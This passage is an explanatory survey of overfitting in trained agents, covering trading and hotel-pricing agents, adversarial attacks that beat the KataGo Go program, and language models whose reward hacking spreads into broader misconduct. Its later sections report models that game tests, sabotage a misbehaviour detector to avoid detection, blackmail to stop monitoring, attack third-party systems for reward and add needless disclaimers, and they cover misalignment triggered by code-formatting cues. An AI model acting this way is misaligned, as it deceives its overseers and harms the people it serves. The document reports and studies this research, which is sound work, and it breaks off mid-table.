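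Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the highest risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. As with the hedging agents' losses, a model of the extremes worked better than one fitted to typical cases.

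For most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes fewer resources than judging whole responses. They also drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. The forecasts do not account for how people may change their questions in real use as they learn what a model can do.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with the rates after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response and counted the misbehaviour. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in actual use. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward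 hacking that they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as inaccurate simulation of the model's tools. More conversations would not have corrected it. Without those differences, the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

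## Trading and pricing agents trained in one market

Trading and pricing agents usually learn from a simulator or past data and then work in a market that has changed. Two recent studies, of volatility trading and hotel pricing, seem to show overfitting to one regime, although some agents in both did badly even in the market they trained in.

### Trading under known pricing laws

Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to trade on implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black-Scholes formula gives an option's market price. Each combination of strike and expiry date has its own implied volatility, and together these form a surface. Some surfaces would allow riskless profits, for example if a call with a strike of 100 cost more than the average of calls with strikes of 90 and 110, or if a call that expires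 later cost less than one that expires sooner.

Zhang generated artificial surfaces that obey these laws and trained a neural network to predict each surface from the previous ones. The agents then learned to trade in the network's simulated market. Nothing forced the network to obey the laws, so its predictions broke them slightly. This opened the way to what Zhang calls ghost arbitrage, or profit that exists only because of the network's errors. To discourage it, Zhang trained some agents on the reward

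$$\text{profit} - \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert w - w^{*}\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the predicted surface, $w^{*}$ is the nearest surface that obeys the laws and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the test, Zhang quadrupled the long-term part of the variance and doubled the short-term part, without retraining the network or the agents. The table compares the profit per step of two agents with that of three simple strategies: never trading, trading at random and following recent trends in volatility.

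| Strategy | Mean, training market | Mean, after shock | Worst 5%, training market | Worst 5%, after shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trades | 0.0191 | 0.0193 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| Follows trends | 0.0146 | 0.0140 | 0.0033 | −0.0039 |
| Trades at random | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | −0.0161 | −0.0297 |
| Agent rewarded for profit | −0.0022 | 0.0016 | −0.0261 | −0.0415 |
| Agent with law penalty | −0.0150 | −0.0111 | −0.0394 | −0.0557 |

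The profit-seeking agent's average over its worst 5% of steps fell from about −0.026 to −0.042, a drop of 0.0154. The same average fell by 0.0136 for random trading, which had learned nothing and so could not have overfitted. Most of the agent's drop is therefore probably what any trader with similar positions would suffer when volatility rises. The average fell by 0.0072 for the trend strategy. It did not fall for the strategy that never trades, but that strategy's profit hardly depends on volatility, so the shock barely tested it.

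The agent also lacked the good training performance that overfitting requires. It lost money in its training market, where never trading earned 0.0191 per step, so it had not even learned to leave its position alone. Its mean profit rose slightly after the shock. If it had learned to exploit ghost arbitrage, it should have made money in the network's market.

Zhang trained each agent only once and describes the results as a case study. The results vary too much between runs to show the penalty's effect. The penalised agent in the table broke the laws more than the unpenalised one, with a mean law penalty of 0.0079 against 0.0070. In a separate series of runs, an agent trained with $\lambda = 10$ had a mean law penalty of 0.0037.

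Zhang also concludes that the simple strategies "fail more gracefully". This conclusion is based on an index that divides the rise in the mean law penalty after the shock by the size of the shock, but the reported index values do not match this definition. The mean law penalty rose by 0.00022 for both the profit-seeking agent and the strategy that never trades, yet the index after the shock is 1.99 for the agent and 0 for the strategy. The trend strategy had the largest rise, 0.00106, but an index value of only 0.38.

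### The "no free lunch" theorem

Zhang's theorem states that no agent can earn appreciably more than the best simple strategy without breaking the laws more or coping worse with the shock. The proof splits profit into a lawful part and a ghost part. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and the best simple strategy $s$,

$$J(\pi) - J(s) = \bigl[J_{\text{lawful}}(\pi) - J_{\text{lawful}}(s)\bigr] + \bigl[J_{\text{ghost}}(\pi) - J_{\text{ghost}}(s)\bigr].$$

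Zhang assumes that $s$ comes within a small $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible lawful profit, so the first bracket is at most $\varepsilon$. He also assumes that extra ghost profit always comes with worse results on the law measures. For a policy that does no worse on those measures, the second bracket is therefore at most zero, and the whole gain is at most $\varepsilon$.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions contain most of the conclusion. The main text also gives a different version of the second assumption, that ghost profit is at least $\alpha$ times the law penalty minus $\beta$. This sets an upper bound on the penalty for a given ghost profit, but the proof there uses it as a lower bound. The appendix avoids the mistake by assuming the required link directly.

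The experiments do not test the theorem, because it concerns agents that out-earn the simple strategies and none of Zhang's agents did. They also conflict with a companion theorem that a larger $\lambda$ can never raise either the law penalty or the profit, since both rose when $\lambda$ went from 20 to 40. The companion theorem applies to the best policy for each $\lambda$, so the likely explanation is again that training did not find the best policies.

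### Two hotels and one fixed rule

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) offers better evidence that a good score can hide unintended behaviour. It simulates two hotels, each selling 100 rooms for the same night over 30 days. Each day, each hotel chooses one of seven prices from 100 to 220. On average, about seven potential guests arrive per day, and each books one of the hotels or walks away. The agent sets the price for one hotel. The other hotel follows a fixed rule that raises its price as its rooms sell, the date approaches or the market strengthens.

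The agent's reward was revenue, but Zhu and Chang wanted it to learn the competitor's pricing discipline as well. The hotel industry's usual measure, revenue per available room, cannot show whether it did, because

$$\text{revenue per available room} = \text{occupancy} \times \text{average price paid}.$$

One early agent filled about 95 percent of its rooms at an average price of 109, earning about 104 per room. In later tests the competitor filled 77 percent at an average of 141, earning 108 per room. Their revenues differed by about 4 percent, although the agent sold nearly every room at a low price while the competitor held rooms back for guests who would pay more.

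Longer exploration and a longer planning horizon did not produce the competitor's discipline. A penalty for undercutting came closer. The agent then earned 107.7 against the competitor's 107.1, with an average price only 0.60 lower. To find what remained wrong, Zhu and Chang compared how often each hotel charged each price. If $d_A(k)$ and $d_B(k)$ are the shares of days on which the agent and the competitor charge price $k$, the distance between them is

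$$L_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{7} \lvert d_A(k) - d_B(k)\rvert.$$

Half of this distance is the share of the agent's prices that would have to change for the two distributions to match. With the undercutting penalty the distance was 0.0459, so about 2.3 percent of prices would have to change. The difference is real but small, and the agent made slightly more money than the competitor.

### Why several prices can be right

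The agent sees its own bookings, the state of the market and the competitor's last three prices, but not how many rooms the competitor has left. The competitor might charge 120 with many rooms left, 140 with fewer and 160 with very few, in situations that look the same to the agent.

Zhu and Chang checked how often this happens by grouping 300,000 simulated days into situations that look alike to the agent. In 85 percent of the groups with enough data, the competitor charged each of at least two prices on at least 5 percent of days. In a follow-up, *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026), they trained a network to predict the competitor's price. It was right 77 percent of the time when given only what the agent can see, and 95 percent when also given the competitor's remaining rooms.

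This makes accuracy a poor guide to how well an agent imitates the competitor. Suppose that, among days that look alike, the competitor charges 120 on 60 percent and 140 on the rest. An agent that always charges 120 matches the competitor's price 60 percent of the time but never charges 140. An agent that picks randomly between the two prices in the same proportions matches only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ percent of the time, but its distribution of prices is the same as the competitor's. In the simulator, always copying the most likely price was 78 percent accurate and left 1.6 percent of prices out of place, while sampling from the predicted prices was 70 percent accurate and left 0.9 percent out of place.

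In a clearer example from the follow-up, an expert bids for advertising space while tracking a budget that the imitating agent cannot see. An agent that copied the most likely bid earned 0.475 per step, close to the expert's 0.482. But it chose the middle bid 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the expert.

### A penalty for departing from market prices

Zhu and Chang's repair starts with a network that learns the probability of each competitor price from what the agent can see. The agent then trains on its daily revenue per available room minus a penalty,

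$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi_M(\cdot \mid o)\bigr),$$

where $o$ is what the agent sees, $\pi$ gives the agent's price probabilities, $\pi_M$ gives the predicted market probabilities and $\beta$ sets the strength. The table compares agents with the competitor they faced.

| Agent | Revenue per room, gap | Occupancy, gap in points | Prices out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
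| Copies the likeliest price | +1.84 | +1.6 | 1.6% |
| Samples from predicted prices | +0.22 | +0.4 | 0.9% |
| Trains on revenue, no penalty | −3.71 | −3.0 | 5.8% |
| Trains on revenue, $\beta = 1$ | −0.91 | −0.6 | 1.3% |
| Trains on revenue, $\beta = 30$ | +0.03 | +0.2 | 1.0% |

With a penalty strength of $\beta = 30$, the agent is almost indistinguishable from the competitor. In the example with prices of 120 and 140, always charging 120 has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ and a daily penalty of about 15. A room sold at 120 adds only 1.2 to the reward, so the agent would have to sell 13 rooms a day to offset the penalty, but only about seven guests arrive on an average day.

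In the follow-up, an imitator that sampled from the predicted prices did about as well as the repaired agent. Training on revenue helped only when the agent's hotel was larger than the competitor's. With 120 rooms, the repaired agent earned 92.0 per room and the imitator 91.3, because the repaired agent filled slightly more rooms at similar prices.

### Weak learning and a debatable goal

The agent without a penalty earned 3.7 less per room than its competitor. It charged slightly higher prices on average and filled fewer rooms, which is inconsistent with gaming revenue by selling too cheaply. Its low score on its own reward suggests incompetence rather than gaming.

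Stronger learning algorithms did not help. In the follow-up, Zhu and Chang trained three more agents on revenue alone. One had a memory, and another learned using a network that could see the competitor's hidden state. All three earned between 93.6 and 95.0 per room, less than the 98.3 earned in the first study by an agent that charged the minimum price every day, a policy that needs no information. Zhu and Chang conclude that training on revenue alone does not produce the discipline they want. The results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that training failed to maximise revenue.

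The agents that earned slightly more than the competitor are better candidates for gaming, but only if matching the competitor was the true objective. A hotel owner might prefer the agent that copied the most likely price, since it earned 1.84 more per room. Guests would welcome the lower prices that the study counts as a fault. The competitor's rule was tuned by hand, and neither study shows that it is the best way to run a hotel. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that if the observed prices are biased or collusive, their method will preserve the flaw.

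### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Designers can overfit too. Zhu and Chang arrived at their penalty after several failed attempts in one simulator, and they note that the right penalty strength depends on the scale of the revenue reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies how this kind of trial and error affects reward functions.

The researchers used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked them by the agents' performance on the true objective. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking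 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 functions. Agents trained on one function scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward function and choose an algorithm for the task. The researchers could assess the work of 22 participants and judged that 15 of them (68 percent) had overfitted. This figure is less convincing than the rankings. It counts anyone who had tried and rejected a function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was only four steps per 200-step episode. The test also did not use the designers' own algorithm settings, so it would not detect cases where the final choice worked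 better with those settings.

The designers' success also varied with the regime, in this case the positions of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the designers' final reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when the food and water were in opposite corners. One designer gave 0.5 points for every step the agent was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far from the water, the best policy under that reward was to stay by the water and never eat.

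### What a test across regimes needs

A market-making agent shows overfitting more clearly than either main study. Market makers offer to buy and sell at slightly different prices and profit from the gap. The agent in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) trained in a market where buy and sell orders were balanced, and made steady profits there. When long spells of mostly buying and mostly selling alternated, it lost heavily and repeatedly reached its inventory limits.

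A fall in profit can also mean that the new market is simply harder. To separate the two causes, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be agents trained in regimes 1 and 2, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be an agent's average profit in each regime. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_2(\pi_1) = \bigl[J_1(\pi_1) - J_2(\pi_2)\bigr] + \bigl[J_2(\pi_2) - J_2(\pi_1)\bigr].$$

The first bracket measures how much harder regime 2 is, even for an agent trained in it. The second measures the loss from training in the wrong regime. Suppose an agent trained in a calm market earns 10 there and 4 in a crisis. If an agent trained in the crisis earns 5 in it, only 1 of the 6 lost comes from training in the wrong market, but if it earns 9, then 5 of the 6 does.

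Neither main study compares old agents with newly trained ones in a changed market. Zhang ran the old agents in the shocked market but trained none there. Zhu and Chang retrained their agents in five versions of the hotel market, with different demand or a different competitor rule, but did not report how agents trained in the original version would do in the others. Their results show that the training method can be repeated, but not that a trained agent can cope with a change.

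An agent's training regime also includes its competitors. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) studied pricing agents that had learned to keep prices high together. The collusion broke down when the agents faced rivals they had not trained with, and further training did not restore it. Zhu and Chang tested their trained agents against each other and found that revenue stayed near 107.5 per room. But all of these agents had learned to imitate the same rule, so the opponent had hardly changed.

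Testing an agent with a volatility shock may also vary the wrong condition. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compared market-making agents on data from 2019 and from 2020, which includes the start of the COVID-19 crisis. It grouped shares by volatility and by liquidity, or how easily they trade. The benefit of training for robustness depended mainly on liquidity.

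A policy trained on varied data can still overfit to one regime if designers select it using data from that regime alone. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), agents learned to trade Bitcoin on data that included several crashes. The researchers then selected policies on data from 2023 and 2024, when the price rose by 289 percent, and tested them in a period when it fell by 34 percent. They attribute most of the gap between validation and test results to this contrast. The selection period should therefore include a falling market, and the final test should use conditions that were not used to choose the policy, reward or penalty.

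A test also needs enough data from each regime to detect a difference. *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026) recommends testing trading agents in several regimes, including periods of stress. Its own test used five training runs and 120 days of trading. The researchers calculate that this gave them less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.3 in the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability).

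## Go programs trained only against themselves

Unlike the hotel agents, which learned to price against one fixed competitor, programs that play the board game Go usually train against copies of themselves, which improve as they do. This method, self-play, has made them far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played so badly that a novice could beat it.

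### What self-play rewards

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations. The number of visits measures the size of this search, and each visit examines roughly one more position. In training, KataGo plays itself, and the network learns to suggest the moves that ranked highest in the search and to predict the winner.

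Let $W(\pi,\sigma)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\sigma$, averaged over both colours. The proxy objective in self-play is to win against copies of oneself, but the true objective is to play well against anyone. A strict version of that aim is to maximise the worst case,

$$\min_{\sigma} W(\pi,\sigma).$$

Training a program to beat recent copies of itself does not necessarily improve this worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training could replace a program that always plays rock with one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, then one that always plays rock again. Each version beats the previous one but still loses every game to some simple opponent.

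Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument that in real games such as Go, cycles of this kind become rarer as players improve. KataGo was therefore a hard test for their attack.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. A Go program normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies during the search, but the attacker used KataGo's, so it could plan around how KataGo actually plays. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

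An untrained attacker would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against early versions from KataGo's published training history. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to one that used more search.

Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. KataGo's network still estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while doing so could change the result, then trained another attacker.

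The second attacker needed 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, about 14 percent of the computing originally estimated for KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the 14 percent to 10 percent. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the ban on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
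|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. It is already superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move, and ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. When the researchers returned to the last position KataGo could still have won in each of five lost games and allowed it a billion visits, it chose a losing move every time.

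### A ring of stones

The attacker builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, which the attacker slowly encircles from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring and wins. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

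KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties again and judge the group much safer than it is. Wu reports in *Go has been un-solved* that similar surrounding groups cause no trouble when they do not form a ring. Wang and colleagues found the same in matched positions, where changing one stone to break the ring barely changed the true state of the game but dramatically changed the evaluations given by many versions of KataGo.

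*Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* compares this to a common programming mistake. A routine that follows connections without recording where it has been works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Large rings are rare in ordinary Go, so a network could learn the simpler rule and lose almost nothing in self-play.

The attacker ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 public games on an online server, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, which is the kind of cycle that was expected to disappear among strong players.

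People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose, and beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The computer attacker, with no further training, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against a third program, ELF OpenGo.

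### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began using ring positions as starting points for 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play training games. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later versions of KataGo. One of their attackers found a new exploit, called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating board positions forbids the recapture. Wu added positions from two new attackers to KataGo's training, which cut one attacker's win rate from 65 percent to 3 percent and the other's from 91 percent to zero. A further 293 processor-days were enough to train an attacker that beat the updated KataGo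 with a larger ring.

For a second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each of nine rounds, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo always learned quickly to beat the current attacker. The nine rounds of defence took 282 processor-days, compared with 5,114 for the attacks, so defending against a known attack took relatively little compute. The researchers then tested the final KataGo against the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, and against others that had not taken part in the rounds.

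The third defence used a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that this caused the miscounting. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

The table shows the new attackers' win rates by the target's visits per move. The last column gives the total compute used to create each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to create the target.

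| Target | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Same | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
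| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Attackers beat every defence, but the first two defences made attacks harder. Against those two, the new attackers won at most 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 72 percent against the undefended KataGo even at ten million visits. The separate attacker in the fifth row won almost no games when its target searched more. The 467 percent figure is high partly because the vision transformer had much less training than KataGo, and partly because most of that attacker's computing went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the attacker took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the target.

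### Self-play, or neural networks in general?

One explanation is that these programs overfitted to the games that self-play produces. Another is that neural networks in general are vulnerable to inputs designed to make them fail, as image classifiers and language models are. Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely cause but do not rule out a general weakness of deep learning.

The vision transformer is good evidence for overfitting to self-play. It learned only from its own games and developed the same weakness as the convolutional programs, despite its different design. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the whole cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

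Self-play also leaves weaknesses that can lose games even when no opponent is trying to exploit them. The vision transformer lost its one game against a professional after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening, the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, which Wu fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem that modern programs all failed to solve, despite their strength in ordinary games.

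More self-play did not remove the weakness to rings. As the vision transformer and a convolutional program trained alongside it grew stronger, both lost more often to the original attacker. That attacker had trained mainly to beat strong programs, which weakens this evidence. But Wang and colleagues noticed a possible reason for the trend while studying an earlier stage of their attack. A weak early version of KataGo often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. A stronger player wastes fewer moves, so it may lose this accidental protection, much as a better optimiser uses up a robot's unplanned safety margin.

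The failed defences fit the other explanation better. After nine rounds, KataGo had played many games in which rings decided the result, but it still misjudged new ones. The variants look nearly the same to a person, and anyone who knows how to stop one can stop the others. If the only problem had been too few rings in self-play, this much practice should have helped more. But the practice was narrow, because every attacker in those rounds used some form of ring and most of KataGo's games were still against itself.

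The gift attack also looks more like an input tailored to one network. It won no games against the original KataGo or the vision transformer, even when they searched very little. Pelrine could reproduce it against KataGo at one visit but not at 256 or 512, whereas a human could make versions of the ring attack work at thousands of visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the underlying weakness may be more common than the attack's win rate suggests.

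The two explanations are compatible. Self-play best explains why several programs never learned to judge rings, and a general weakness of neural networks best explains why KataGo did not generalise from the rings it learned about to the rest. Training the same network by a method other than self-play would separate the causes more cleanly, but neither study did this. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

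### What a failed attack proves

KataGo's ratings and its record against strong players did not reveal the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited rings before their attack. An attacker can find such a failure because its moves steer the game into positions that normal play rarely reaches. By contrast, the predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker agents' falls selected only from ordinary starting poses.

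An attack can prove that a weakness exists, but it may fail only because the attacker trained badly. In rounds five, six and eight of the repeated defence, the attackers did poorly, so those versions of KataGo looked robust. The ninth attacker later beat all three, even at 4,096 visits. The original attack had also made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly improved, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that a program is safe.

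Searches that need less compute can test more possibilities. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, a method that looks for game settings in which an agent fails, without having to train an opponent. But searching over positions instead of playing through whole games may turn up bad positions that the agent would never allow to arise. Wang and colleagues built by hand a position that is trivial for a human to win, but from which KataGo, playing against itself, lost 40 percent of the time. The position looks nothing like one from a real game.

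Attackers can also game their own reward. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it dragged games out to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. An attacker could gain reward by stalling in a position that looked won at that moment but would be lost if play continued. The researchers began to score these games as losses, at −1, and the share that reached the limit fell from 59 percent to 22 percent. But a crushing defeat could score as low as −1.35, so stalling was still better than losing badly. The attacker stopped stalling when they lowered the score for it to −1.6.

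## Language models whose cheating depends on the kind of task

Tseng and colleagues changed their Go attacker's score to stop it from stalling. If nobody closes a loophole, a model may learn more than how to use it. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a language model on programming tasks whose tests it could pass without solving the problem. They taught it about the shortcuts through hints in its instructions or invented documents in its earlier training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

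The model committed sabotage in 12 percent of its attempts at a safety-research task. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misaligned behaviour, probably to avoid detection. The programming tasks did not reward this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to broad misbehaviour.

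Jose and Stastny reproduced it in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong so that honest solutions would fail, and hinted at the shortcuts. They scored each trained model from 0 to 1 on misbehaviour in other settings. An automated auditor rated the model on eight kinds of misconduct. In two scripted scenarios, it could also blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and frame a human trader so that the firm would expand its AI trading. The score rose as models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The cheating is therefore a more likely cause of the increase than reinforcement learning in general.

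### Well behaved in conversation

Anthropic tried to correct its model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer, on chat-like prompts. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. This is overfitting to one regime, because the safety training changed behaviour mainly on prompts like those used in training. A safety test using only chat questions would not have revealed the problem.

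Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how narrow such a repair can be. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. The models then gave acceptable answers to the usual test questions, but misbehaved again when asked to answer as Python code.

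Mixing the good and bad examples together had a similar result. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When it was told to format the answer as code, the rate was 25.0 percent. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1 percent on ordinary questions and 43.3 percent with the formatting instructions. When insecure code made up only 20 percent of the mixture, the rates with those instructions were still 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

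The cue can also be a topic outside programming. Another experiment mixed ordinary recipes with recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. One GPT-4o model, trained on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes, never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but did so 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry.

All of these were single questions with written answers, so the difference between chat and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, cannot be the whole explanation. Misbehaviour seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the conditions in which the model learned to misbehave. Anthropic's model had learned to cheat while programming, so programming brought the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on fixed examples, not by reinforcement learning, so their percentages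 may not apply to Anthropic's setting.

### Permission to take the shortcut

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut was allowed. It was the most reliable of the remedies they tested. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny got the same result with an instruction that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models that learned to cheat under this instruction scored about as low on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

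A plausible explanation is that the permission changes what the reward reinforces, because the act then follows instructions. Without permission, the model earns reward for an act it has reason to think its developers would reject, so training may strengthen a general willingness to act against them.

The evidence for the method is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. In *Countdown-Code*, two small models cheated almost every time while their training prompts pointed to the shortcut, but almost never after the researchers removed that text. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the permission could trigger broad misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with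 written reasoning, as Anthropic's models probably do. A test that only removes the permission would not detect this effect.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission before any reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance of the four highest scores all falling in that group would be 1 in 126. The documents had already increased misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario before the reinforcement learning, but the gap between the groups remained when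 the researchers left that scenario out. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore did not reliably predict how learning to cheat would affect its behaviour.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by Qi and colleagues, in which researchers set out to create a reward-seeking model by training it in deliberately vulnerable environments. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting agents attacked third parties' systems in simulated tests to obtain higher rewards. These attacks directly raised the agents' scores, unlike sabotaging a detection tool, so they are closer to ordinary reward hacking on a larger scale. Because the researchers built the environments to encourage such behaviour, the result shows that training can produce it but does not show how often ordinary training does.

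Anthropic also had trouble with its ordinary training that month. Phan and colleagues report that the company rolled back a run after agents learned to address reviewers not mentioned in their instructions, and to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's announcements, adds that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning.

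### Ten kinds of task

In September 2026, Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, published CheatBench, a benchmark for comparing cheating across different kinds of work. In most tasks, the agent can come across a clue that leads to a forbidden source of help. For example, one task is a contest of visual and geographic knowledge in which the agent must work out where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

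The prompts often don't state the prohibition, just as an interviewer wouldn't, so the agent has to infer it from the purpose of the task, much as with the regulations in SocioHack. An attempt to cheat counts even if it fails or the agent later admits to it. The table gives the percentage of episodes with an attempt for four of the nine agents.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
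|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | 62 | 92 | 90 | 98 |
| Photographs and jigsaws | 10 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
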